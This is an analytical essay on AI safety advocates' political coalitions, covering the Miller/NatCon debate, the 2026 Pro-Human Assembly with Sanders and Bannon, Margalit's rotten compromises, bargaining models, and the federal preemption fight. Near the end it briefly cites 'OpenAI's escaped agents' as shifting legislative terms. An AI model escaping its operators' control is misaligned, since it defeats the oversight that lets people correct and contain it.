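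Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong member, liked the idea of appealing to conservatives in their own language but thought Miller had mostly demonised everyone associated with AI. Miller's talk listed "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong that produced much AI safety research, among the followers of a false religion. Sotala expected that anyone the talk persuaded would discount the people who know most about the technical problem. Miller replied that moral stigma is advocates' main power, and that technical safety work often just makes the companies look responsible. Advocates who allied with the right on Miller's terms would therefore lose some of their friends inside the labs.

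Some participants in the wider forum debate made a more moderate case for engagement. They argued that advocates should work with conservatives on particular bills, be just as willing to work with left-wing critics of AI, and keep saying that the issue belongs to neither party. Opposition to chemical and biological weapons has stayed fairly nonpartisan in the United States, so perhaps AI safety could too.

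One of the critics' three main objections was complicity. A critic argued that the administration was doing plainly illegal things and getting away with them because the people in power ignored the law, so refusing to join its supporters was more than a display of virtue. The same critic granted that survival matters more than even liberal democracy. The strength of this objection depends on what the advocate does. Giving a talk about superintelligence contributes very little to an unlawful deportation, but campaigning to keep a friendly Republican in Congress contributes more, because the politician will vote on immigration as well as AI.

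The critic also objected that the commitment would not last. They saw the MAGA movement as loyal to Trump above any principle, so an alliance with it could collapse if he changed his mind. Many of the complaints also seemed easy to satisfy without making AI any safer. For example, a company could respond to conservatives who object to "woke" chatbots by building one that isn't. The critic would happily have allied with the Catholic Church, because its belief in human dignity seemed likely to outlast any president.

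The last objection was that the aims barely overlap. A sceptic thought that nationalists wanted protection from AI as they did from trade and immigration, and would not support technical safety research or international monitoring of computing power. Someone who had reviewed the complaints reported from the conference replied that only two of eleven were protectionist, and that much of the rest, such as distrust of unaccountable technology executives, was common ground. The sceptic answered that almost none of it was about safety, and that the populists would be useful only as tie-breakers on single issues. Even that could be worth having on an issue such as the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 two months earlier.

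Much of this dispute depends on what the advocate wants. If the only goal is to stop development, allies need only call for a stop, whatever their reasons. An advocate who wants detailed safety standards, or a treaty with inspections, needs allies who care about the content of the law, and Bannon's audience may not care about that.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

A year later, the Future of Life Institute publicly tried a much broader alliance at the Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington on 15 September 2026 before nearly 300 people. The assembly followed the declaration of principles from the New Orleans meeting, and its speakers were as mixed as the declaration's signatories. According to Scripps News, they included the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Salvatore Cordileone, the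 Catholic Archbishop of San Francisco. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) also lists Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, and Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after interacting with a chatbot.

Sanders and Bannon drew most of the attention. They spoke one after the other and, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*, did not appear on stage together. Both attacked the "oligarchs" who run the technology companies and wanted the government to restrain them, but they agreed on little else.

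| | Sanders | Bannon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main demand | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until safety rules exist | Curbs on AI companies, after first cutting China off |
| Means | An act of Congress | Executive action by Trump |
| China | A treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | No American chips or capital for China, and no Chinese nationals in American labs |
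| Cold War model | Reagan's arms agreements with Gorbachev | The containment of the Soviet Union |

The two policies on China are compatible in principle. During the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it, and a president could do the same with AI. But Bannon wanted to sever ties instead of negotiating. It would also be harder to agree on a pause with a government whose scientists the United States had just expelled.

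The conflict over legislation also matters. Stan reports in *Hit the brakes* (2026) that Bannon thought Congress would take too long. He may well be right, but executive action depends entirely on Trump, who had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax the day before. A later president can also undo it, as Trump did with Biden's executive order. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September.

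Bannon was also hostile to the labs' new support for a slower pace. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for one that weekend, and many advocates hoped to hold them to it, but Bannon told the assembly that the companies were using a crisis to create "a moat, a cartel". An advocate allied with both Bannon and Anthropic's safety researchers would have to explain each alliance to the other ally.

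Sanders's spokesperson said that he and Bannon did not wish to appear together and were not coordinating their efforts, according to Il Foglio, which wrongly describes the two men as the organisers. This had little effect on the headlines. Stan's article says that the pair "unite on AI", and Daily Maverick's *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026), a Reuters story, says that they would "together" call for restrictions. Sanders had made no agreement with Bannon, but a casual reader would probably have thought that he had.

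### Whether the ally will stay

The assembly also tested the prediction that right-wing allies would drop away if Trump came out in favour of AI. Trump clearly did, and Bannon spoke anyway. Bannon had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence by October 2025, as CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* reports, and the Pro-Human declaration the following March, so he has been a more reliable ally than the critics at LessWrong expected.

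However, Bannon has not had to choose between AI safety and Trump. He criticises the president's AI policy but blames the technology companies for it, which lets him stay loyal to Trump. If Trump cut off Chinese access to American chips and did nothing else, Bannon could claim to have won much of what he asked for, while the safety advocates would have gained almost nothing.

A single podcaster also does not amount to a movement. Two Republican members of Congress spoke at the assembly, but House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, according to NPR. Nobody yet knows how Republican legislators would vote on a serious pause if Trump opposed it. The near-unanimous Senate vote on state laws is encouraging, but it only required senators to leave the states alone.

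How reliable an ally must be depends on the task. A senator who votes for a safety bill has helped even if they lose interest the next day, but a treaty needs people who will defend it for a decade. It would be a mistake to refuse the senator's vote because they might not defend a treaty, or to count on the senator to defend a treaty because of that vote.

### Margalit's rotten compromises

Some alliances might be wrong however useful they are. The philosopher Avishai Margalit has the best-known account of where the limit lies. In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006) and the later book *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, he defends most political compromise, especially for the sake of peace. But he rules out a rotten compromise, which he defines as "an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime", meaning one of cruelty and humiliation. He concludes that people must avoid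 such compromises "come what may" (quoted in Commonweal).

An agreement can be rotten because of its terms or because of the partner. The American founders' compromise over slavery was rotten because of its terms, and one rotten clause spoils the whole agreement. Agreements with a rotten partner are harder to judge. *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise*, in Philosophy Now, uses the Munich Agreement of 1938 as its model case. That agreement handed part of Czechoslovakia to Germany and so strengthened a regime whose purpose was cruel.

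Margalit thinks that dealing with Stalin was more acceptable than dealing with Hitler. Stalin's regime was monstrously cruel, but the Nazis denied that some people counted morally at all, which Margalit regards as an attack on morality itself. Even so, his test applies to each agreement separately, so fighting Hitler alongside Stalin could be acceptable even though the clause on returning Soviet citizens, many of whom had good reason to expect prison or death, looks rotten.

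The Pro-Human declaration easily passes Margalit's test. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists some of its 33 principles, such as no legal personhood for AI systems, labels showing people whether they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms. Nobody agreed to any cruelty in return for Bannon's signature. The assembly passes too, since Sanders and Bannon made no agreement there. Speaking at NatCon is a harder case for anyone who thinks that the Trump administration's treatment of immigrants is inhuman in Margalit's sense, because several of the people responsible for it also spoke there. But Miller did not promise to support that treatment, and his talk did little to maintain it.

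A bill that paused frontier training and also expelled every Chinese researcher from American labs would be a harder case. The expulsion would certainly humiliate thousands of people by treating them as suspects because of where they were born. It probably falls short of maintaining an inhuman regime, since Margalit reserves that term for systematic cruelty. An advocate could still reasonably refuse the bill, because Margalit's test rules out only the very worst bargains and leaves merely bad ones to ordinary judgment.

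Margalit's rule against rotten compromises, "come what may", is also doubtful when extinction is a real threat. A rotten compromise that saved everyone would leave some people under a cruel regime, but without it they would die along with everyone else. Margalit could reply that politicians nearly always exaggerate how necessary such bargains are, which is a good reason for suspicion but not for an absolute rule.

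The Key Reporter's *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* describes another of Margalit's ideas, that people see politics both as economics, where everything can be traded, and as religion, where some things are sacred. Miller's position combines the two. He would bargain with almost any conservative who opposes superintelligence, but he regards building superintelligence as evil and its builders as apostates. Most of his critics at LessWrong were more willing to talk to the builders, and some treated the rule of law as non-negotiable.

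### Reagon on coalitions and homes

In 1981 Bernice Johnson Reagon, a singer and civil rights organiser who founded the group Sweet Honey in the Rock, gave a talk at a women's music festival in California, later published as *Coalition Politics: Turning the Century*. Her audience was struggling with differences between black and white women. She told them that they were confusing a coalition with a home, and that people who judge a coalition by whether they feel good in it are really looking for a home. She described a home as a place where people look after each other and can decide whom to let in, and a coalition as a place where they work with people they may not like or trust, because they can't survive otherwise.

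She thought coalition work should feel threatening, and that if it doesn't, people probably aren't doing it. For that reason, nobody can live in a coalition. People go for a few hours, then return to their own group to recover.

On this account, Sanders acted sensibly at the assembly. He said what he thought, called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" in front of an audience that included Trump's supporters, and left. The organisers promised "a space grounded in trust", which sounds more like a home, but Sanders and Bannon probably could not have attended if trust had been a condition of entry.

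Reagon might still have doubted that the assembly was a coalition, because speaking in turn does not require anyone to give anything up. The workshops that produced the declaration were closer to what she had in mind, because unions, churches and conservative groups had to agree on a text. The real test would come if Sanders and Bannon had to agree on a single China policy.

Her distinction also helps with the LessWrong debate. Much of it was about whether Miller was a member of the community in good standing, given how he insults people on Twitter, which is a question about a home. A coalition depends on whether conservatives who heard his talk would help to stop a dangerous training run, and members who find Miller unbearable might still think they would.

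Reagon's argument has an important limit here, because she was speaking to people who would bear the danger of the coalition themselves. When an American citizen decides to put up with Bannon, a Chinese colleague may bear more of the risk. The American's willingness to feel uncomfortable doesn't settle whether it is fair to expose the colleague to that risk.

### What happened to feminists and conservatives

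Sociologists have studied few alliances of this kind in detail. The most useful work is Nancy Whittier's *Frenemies* (2018), about American feminists and conservatives who opposed pornography, child sexual abuse and violence against women from the 1980s onwards. Both sides thought these things were harmful, but feminists blamed men's power over women, while conservatives were more inclined to blame sexual immorality or crime.

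Anti-pornography feminists and conservatives mostly kept apart, though they sometimes supported the same measures. In 1984 Indianapolis passed an ordinance, based on the work of the feminists Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin, that would have let women sue over harm caused by pornography. A conservative Republican sponsored it on the city council, and the courts struck it down. Two years later a commission set up by Ronald Reagan's attorney general borrowed the feminist language of harm to women. But its recommendations focused heavily on enforcing obscenity law, which these feminists thought failed to address the real problem. Other feminists accused them of joining the right, and the accusation damaged their reputation even though there was no formal alliance. The association seems to have done much less harm to conservatives.

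Campaigners against child sexual abuse presented the issue as above politics. This helped them win attention and new laws, but the feminist argument about power within the family faded, and policy came to focus on punishing and tracking offenders.

Feminists did best with the Violence Against Women Act, which Congress passed in 1994 as part of a large crime bill. Whittier describes the relationship behind it as an ambivalent alliance. Conservatives could vote for it as a measure against crime, while feminists got money for services and kept an organised role in writing and renewing the law. Later versions added protections for immigrants, Native American women, and gay and transgender people, some despite strong conservative opposition. But the act also gave a lot of money to police and prosecutors, which many feminists came to regret.

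Neither movement converted the other. Conservatives took up some feminist language without adopting feminist views on the family, and feminists didn't become social conservatives. The side with more power in government tended to decide what a shared concern turned into, unless the weaker side had people in the room when the text was written. This is discouraging for advocates who hope that Bannon's audience will come to care about alignment research. But it suggests that they can get something lasting from people who never agree with them, if they stay involved in the drafting. (How alliances alter a movement's demands is the subject of the next section.)

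The pornography case is a warning about Sanders's approach in particular. Avoiding coordination kept the feminists' principles intact, but it did not protect their reputation and left them with less control over how the government used their arguments.

Whittier's evidence comes from three campaigns in one country, all about sexual violence. An AI treaty is a very different sort of policy, and three cases can't show how often such alliances succeed, but they are still better evidence than a single analogy with Stalin.

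### Does an alliance legitimise the ally?

The legitimation objection is that working with people on AI makes them more respectable, and that they will use this respectability to promote their other causes. If a Nobel laureate and a nationalist podcaster both sign a letter, some readers will think a little better of the podcaster. He may also gain listeners who first tune in to hear about AI and then keep listening to him on immigration.

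There is some evidence that AI campaigns introduce audiences to other causes. Joe Allen, an organiser of Humans First, promoted its town halls on Bannon's programme. Spitfire News reports that one in Tallahassee featured Alice Rothbauer, a former volunteer at an anti-abortion pregnancy centre, and the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer. That doesn't show that anyone at the event changed their mind about abortion.

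One reply is that Bannon doesn't need the help. He has been a White House strategist and has a large audience of his own, so appearing before 300 people makes little difference to his standing. The advocates probably gained more from his fame than he did from theirs. This reply is less convincing for an obscure extremist, whose standing might rise a great deal with an invitation from a respected institute. It oddly implies that advocates may do less harm by working with a famous objectionable person than with an unknown one.

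Another reply is that each ally lends the other respectability. Conservatives who would never listen to Sanders may take superintelligence seriously because Bannon does. But conservatives could object on the same grounds that Bannon is making a socialist respectable.

Advocates can also limit the effect by saying exactly what they agree about. A joint letter limited to a request for safety tests gives readers less reason to infer general approval than a joint rally would. Hosts bear more responsibility than fellow speakers because they choose whom to invite. The Future of Life Institute, not Sanders, put Bannon on the programme, so it had more of a duty to make clear which of Bannon's views it rejected.

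These replies work best when the objectionable views have nothing to do with AI. They work badly for Bannon's demand to remove Chinese nationals from the labs, because he presented it as AI policy at an AI safety conference, and a listener could easily assume that AI safety advocates want it too. The institute therefore risked legitimising the proposal as well as Bannon, and the fact that he was already famous doesn't excuse that. Even an advocate who thinks the institute was right to invite him would be making a mistake by saying nothing about the proposal.

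Refusing to ally with someone also affects how others see AI safety. If only left-wing politicians appear at AI safety events, Republicans may conclude that AI safety is a left-wing cause and vote against it. Legitimizing objectionable views does real harm, but advocates have to weigh that harm against this risk.

### Allies on the left

Many AI safety advocates lean left, so they tend to worry about Bannon and treat Sanders as a normal politician. Conservatives often see it the other way round. The Daily Wire quotes a critic who found it hard to tell whether the left was on China's side or just naive. The treasury secretary and the investor Marc Andreessen attacked Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists to a discussion of AI risk in April 2026. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports his reply that if Trump can sit down with Xi, American scientists can sit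 down with Chinese ones.

Sanders shares important aims with AI safety advocates, since his bill would ban superintelligence and he wants a treaty. A conservative advocate who fears extinction should probably find him more useful than Bannon, however much they dislike his economics. But his power is limited, because he has one vote in the Senate and cannot make Trump negotiate, although Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly.

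The reliability objection also applies to the left. If a right-wing populist might be content with an AI that flatters Trump, a left-wing one might be content with a publicly owned, taxpayer-funded AI. Neither system would be less likely to escape human control. Sanders avoids this problem by wanting a ban regardless of who owns the system, but many of his supporters are mainly angry about billionaires and jobs. Overlap with the AI ethics camp can also be shallow, because some of its members think extinction is a distraction. One participant in the LessWrong debate thought it was a double standard to reject them for this and then court nationalists who share even fewer aims. The reply was that conservatives had far more power, which is a legitimate reason but will not always be true.

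A shared demand for safety rules passes Margalit's test whether the partner is Sanders or Bannon. A treaty with Beijing needs closer scrutiny because China's government imprisons dissidents and has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs. Margalit's warning about partners applies to that government more obviously than to anyone at the assembly. A treaty that only limited AI development would not maintain this repression, but one that gave the government new means of surveillance, or secured its agreement through silence about the camps, might.

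Archbishop Cordileone does well on some of these tests and badly on others. Progressives object to his opposition to abortion and same-sex marriage as strongly as they object to much of what Bannon believes. But the LessWrong critic was prepared to trust the Catholic Church as an ally, because its concern for human dignity is old and does not depend on Trump. An advocate who wants allies for a decade-long treaty might do better with an archbishop than with a politician whose views are more agreeable.

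## How broad coalitions change what is asked for

Each partner that joins a coalition brings votes, money or credibility, but the coalition also needs that partner's agreement on what to ask for, so its demands tend to change as it grows.

A coalition's credibility can matter more than its size. Legislators vote on many bills they have no time to study, so they look for clues about which ones are safe to support. A senator who receives a letter from a hundred AI researchers learns that AI researchers are worried. If a teachers' union and a conservative church group sign it too, the senator also learns that supporting the bill probably won't start a political fight in the senator's home state. The groups' joint support is convincing partly because they rarely agree.

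But every new partner can refuse to sign. When partners disagree, the drafters can cut whatever somebody objects to, add something for everybody, or choose words vague enough for all of them to accept. The Pro-Human declaration is long, which suggests that its drafters added a good deal. An advocate who joined to prevent extinction may end up campaigning for a long list on which extinction is one item, or for a text that makes no definite commitment about it.

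### Vague words, shared rules and traded support

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, calls an alliance conflationary if it depends on its members using one word for different things. The term comes from *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, in which Critch recalls asking about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by consciousness. They gave 17 different answers, ranging from introspection to the sense of balance, and most were surprised by the others' answers. Yet nearly all agreed that consciousness was valuable. The interviews were informal and Critch reported them from memory, so they are weak evidence about consciousness, but the concept is still useful.

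The more meanings a word has, the more people can rally behind it. A precise definition would split them, so the alliance lasts only if its members avoid defining the word, on purpose or out of habit. Critch suggests, without arguing the case, that "safety" and "alignment" may work this way. "Safe AI" could mean a chatbot that won't encourage a teenager's suicide or a superintelligence that won't kill everyone, and a law that secures the first may do nothing about the second. "Pro-human" is even vaguer. Vagueness does little harm at a rally, but a statute has to define its terms, and some members may then find that they meant different things.

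Groups can also knowingly support the same rule for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) gives the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. His *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than about its purpose. They would not support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, for instance, though Baptists might.

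Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power station to install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, since power stations now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. A rule that limited pollution and let each plant decide how to comply would have been cheaper, but it would not have protected the eastern mines.

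Bannon made a bootlegger accusation when he told the Pro-Human Assembly that the labs wanted a cartel. A rich lab might well support costly safety tests that its smaller rivals can't afford. Yandle thought that workers seek protection from competition and new technology just as companies do, so a union that wants AI kept out of its members' jobs also fits the theory. The lab and the union can still be good partners, since a law can be good even if somebody profits from it. But advocates should read the details of a bill carefully, especially if it requires the tests that the largest labs already run instead of requiring their models to be safe.

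Groups that want different rules can still help each other by trading. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares most about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for a cause they care less about, and each thinks the world is better for it. Politicians make similar trades, as when an independent senator supports several government bills in return for one policy they care about more.

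Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust, of two kinds. Each side needs factual trust that the other is keeping its promise, and counterfactual trust that the other would not have done the same thing anyway. If Paul was already about to give up meat, Victoria gains nothing from the deal. Coalition partners often face this problem, because a child safety group that would have fought an AI company anyway concedes nothing by promising to fight it.

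### A bargain and a veto

Suppose that Congress is considering two measures. One would make the labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. The other is preemption, a federal law's overriding of state laws on the same matter, which here means state laws on AI. A safety group badly wants the tests and would mildly prefer to keep the state laws. A growth group sincerely believes that fifty sets of state rules would hold back a technology that could save many lives, and regards the tests as a nuisance. A child protection group fought for some of the state laws and would hate to lose them. These invented scores show what each group gains or loses compared with Congress doing nothing:

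| | Tests | Preemption | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety group | +10 | −3 | +7 |
| Growth group | −2 | +8 | +6 |
| Child protection group | +1 | −9 | −8 |

If neither the safety group nor the growth group can pass its favourite measure alone, but together they have the votes, they should agree to support both measures. The safety group then gains 7 and the growth group gains 6. Each group only has to check its own row, so it doesn't matter that groups with different values have no common unit for adding up their scores.

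Now suppose that the safety group needs the child protection group's votes, or has promised not to act without it. The package would leave the child protection group 8 points worse off, so it refuses. Nothing passes, and the safety group gets 0 instead of 7.

A different package might still work if the growth group offered to exempt child protection laws from preemption. If this reduces the growth group's gain by 3 and removes the child protection group's entire loss, the three groups gain 7, 3 and 1, and everyone can agree again. But if a union then joins and wants an exemption for workplace laws that would reduce the growth group's gain by another 4, the growth group would lose 1 overall and leave. Exemptions that are each reasonable can together leave no bargain that everyone would accept.

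The veto has its uses, though. Imagine that the growth group could pass preemption alone unless the other two joined forces to block it. Without an alliance, the safety group gains 7 if the growth group offers the package (perhaps because it is unsure of its votes) and loses 3 if it simply takes preemption. With the alliance, the safety group gets 0 either way. If *p* is the chance that the growth group would offer the package, the safety group's expected score without the alliance is:

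7*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 3

This is negative if *p* is below 30%. A safety group should therefore join the alliance if it doubts it will ever get a decent offer, and otherwise stay out. But *p* can rise after the group has joined.

### One demand or many

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a very large coalition with a single demand, a ban on superintelligence. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the suggestion that campaigners should also oppose AI art and robotic weapons to make the message simply "anti-AI". They argue that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity", because people who disagree about art and drones can all agree that humanity shouldn't go extinct. The coalition would lose some of those people if it turned away anyone with the wrong opinion on drones, or if it made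 members accept a long list of demands.

Supporters of broad coalitions cite the Cold War as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union each thought the other a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear war as a different kind of threat. They could therefore set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons without changing their views of each other.

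A single demand gives potential members little to object to but only one reason to join, and that reason will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction. The Cold War governments did not need to be convinced that nuclear weapons were dangerous, because both had seen what one does to a city.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues for a similar discipline in what advocates say in public. The essay imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035, and who spends the time between her warnings to Congress tweeting about zoning reform. People would start to doubt how worried she was. Safety advocates have to engage in politics because they want governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties, but the essay argues that their opinions on housing or the Middle East use up credibility that belongs to the whole movement.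 It recommends that safety organisations take no position on unrelated issues, that their public figures keep unrelated causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties.

The essay's main evidence is climate change. Everyone has an interest in a habitable planet, but the issue still became partisan in the United States. According to the essay, this was partly because the fossil fuel industry worked to make it partisan, and partly because climate activists took up so many other left-wing causes that sceptical Republicans thought supporting climate action meant supporting the rest. One reader thought this too simple and pointed out that close to half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, favour climate action. The industry's efforts might also have been enough on their own, in which case the issue would have become partisan even if activists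 had stayed silent about other causes such as housing.

The essay still recommends broad alliances, with allies on both sides. An advocate can work with a union on a bill about AI without adopting the union's view of the minimum wage.

Alexander McCoy of Humans First and John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, would go much further in taking up other people's concerns. Sherman mainly fears extinction too, but told Transformer that advocates have to "take side roads to get to the destination". A family in Ohio might have a father uneasy about AI at work, a teenager who is always on ChatGPT, and a new data centre behind the local school. Sherman thinks a real movement would take up all these worries. McCoy blames them all on a small group of unaccountable billionaires and executives who are accumulating enormous power. He argues that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money,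 and that people AI is already hurting will fight hardest.

Leicht fears that a broad coalition would turn AI safety into an "omnicause" and that extinction risk would drop out of any law that passed. In his view, the demands that draw a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres or a child safety bill, don't necessarily make good policy. The reply in Transformer is that extinction is already at the bottom of the public's list of worries about AI, so advocates may need to combine it with other causes to get it into a law at all.

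The popular demands differ in how much they would help. A national moratorium on data centres would restrain the labs directly, whatever its supporters' motives, whereas a single town's refusal may only move the data centre to the next town. Age checks for chatbots would not affect frontier training. A safety advocate can reasonably join the campaign for the moratorium and leave age checks to others, or support age checks openly as a favour to be returned. McCoy's approach works badly if advocates support everything in the hope that some of it will matter.

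AI safety advocates have more reason to join with AI ethics groups than the hostility between the two camps suggests. Whether people fear biased software or extinction, the same few companies are responsible, and many of the remedies are the same, including outside scrutiny, legal liability and slower research. Safety advocates could bring urgency to an alliance, while ethics groups have more practice at debunking the industry's promises. One reader of *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* said that safety-minded people with closer ties to the left would have been more wary of commercial motives and might not have gone to work for the labs.

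The essay replies that much of the left regards AI as a scam that doesn't work, which contradicts the premise of AI safety. The two groups can still ally on liability, because both can want AI companies to pay for the damage their products cause, whether they think those products are dangerous because they work badly or because they are too capable. The disagreement matters more for drastic measures such as an international halt. Legislators are unlikely to accept the drawbacks of a halt unless they understand its purpose, and an ally who tells them that the technology is mostly hype will make that purpose harder to explain.

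### The preemption fight

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill offered almost nothing in their place, so safety advocates, child safety groups, unions and populist Republicans could all oppose it without agreeing on what a good federal law would be. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn agreed with Ted Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on copying artists' voices and likenesses. Critics including Steve Bannon attacked the deal, and Blackburn soon abandoned it. The Senate then voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium from the bill.

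Leicht's *The Flood* describes the alliance as "almost impossibly broad", with members who in 2016 might have been at the Democratic convention or on the editorial board of Breitbart, a right-wing news site. Such an alliance is good at blocking things because its members only have to agree on what they oppose. The moratorium vote may overstate the alliance's strength, though. In an earlier essay, Leicht suggested that the "tech right", the technology investors and officials around Trump, did not fight hard for the moratorium once it had become prominent and looked likely to lose.

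The alliance faced a harder test in 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It proposed a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, with better enforcement, and more money and authority for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. In exchange, the industry would get preemption of many state laws on AI development. This was roughly the package in the worked example.

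Prominent safety groups forcefully rejected the draft. They called preemption a nonstarter and said it showed that the industry had captured the drafters. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht writes that the ads left out what the draft would do for safety and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. This is a clear case of a coalition changing what a safety group talks about.

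Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the groups refused it for two reasons. They expected state laws and growing public concern to keep improving the terms on offer, and thought a mediocre federal law might end the pressure for a better one. They had also committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the moratorium. Most of its members, such as child safety groups and unions, would never give up state laws in return for rules about frontier models. Leicht also takes a third argument seriously. If Democrats are going to write the eventual law, and no Democrat can win a majority against labour, child safety groups, industry and public opinion all at once, a safety movement that abandons its allies will have nobody to pass its bills.

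Leicht thinks these choices were reasonable but had serious downsides. He concedes that the draft would probably have failed anyway. He worries more that politicians who care about frontier safety but disagree with the coalition on copyright, privacy or jobs may keep quiet after seeing what happened to Trahan. He also thinks the movement relies too heavily on one strategy and risks acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". He wants more safety organisations with different politics, some funded by newly rich lab employees, so that Republicans, moderates and left-wing populists can each hear the case from somebody they trust. These organisations would sometimes fight each other, which Leicht would welcome because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best.

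His earlier essay argues for trading preemption for frontier safety with the tech right. It holds that the tech right at least understands the technology, and that populists who propose strict bills in opposition may behave differently once they have to govern. But the essay also gives a reason to stay with the populists. It suggests that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, attacked safety advocates more freely than he attacked opponents worried about jobs or children because safety advocates had no Republican senators on their side. If so, an alliance with Republican populists gives safety advocates some protection, which they would lose by making a separate deal.

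Ord's point about counterfactual trust makes the promise to the alliance look more questionable. Child safety groups and unions had their own reasons to fight the moratorium and would presumably have done so without any promise from safety advocates. If the advocates gave up the freedom to negotiate in return, they may have conceded more than they needed to. But they will need the same partners again, and few groups will work with them if they desert their allies at the first good offer.

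By 4 December 2026, the bet on waiting looked better than it had when Leicht wrote. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The third, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. The advertisements evidently did not deter Trahan, although they may have deterred others.

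OpenAI's escaped agents and the warnings of departing researchers probably did more than the alliance to change the terms. None of the three proposals is law. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it will need many Republicans, and some of them may ask for preemption in return. If they do, the safety groups will face the same choice again over a better bill, and the same partners will still hold a veto.

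### Do diverse coalitions succeed more often?

Political scientists have tested whether coalitions of unlikely partners win more often, though not in AI policy. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that combined different types of interests, such as businesses and charities, were significantly more successful than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but did worse on issues that attracted few.

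Junk's explanation is that policymakers worry more about a backlash when an issue is prominent, so they value signs of broad support. Competition from other lobbyists also pushes members of a diverse coalition to overcome their differences. On a less prominent issue, the coalition still has to work to stay together but gains less from doing so.

If this carries over to the United States, a broad alliance was the right choice for a fight as prominent as the one over the moratorium. A small group of specialists might do better on the technical details of a testing standard that few lobbyists notice. However, Junk measured whether coalitions got what they asked for. A coalition that dropped its hardest demand to keep its members can still score well on that measure, so the results don't settle Leicht's worry about losing the central aim.

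*Lobbying Makes Strange Bedfellows* (2018), which drew on 72 European Commission policies and 143 interviews with lobbyists, found that alliances between business and other interests usually form on issues that the public and the media care about. Those that form on obscure issues may therefore be unusual, and something other than their diversity could explain why they fail.

US federal agencies must invite public comments on the rules they propose. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) examined organisations' jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not those from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions.

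This suggests that putting Sanders and Bannon on the same programme may not be enough. A teachers' union, a medical association and a church might impress an agency more than two politicians from opposite parties would. Congress could be different, because legislators, unlike agency officials, need votes from both parties. The result also seems to conflict with Junk's, because diversity helped even though few agency rules are well known. The two studies may both be right, since they covered different countries and kinds of decision and defined diversity differently.

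Dwidar (2021), in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, studied whether groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor influenced rules on behalf of their most disadvantaged members. Working in a coalition was not by itself associated with more influence, but a coalition's organisational diversity and money were. Safety advocates would therefore probably gain little influence by recruiting more groups just like their own.

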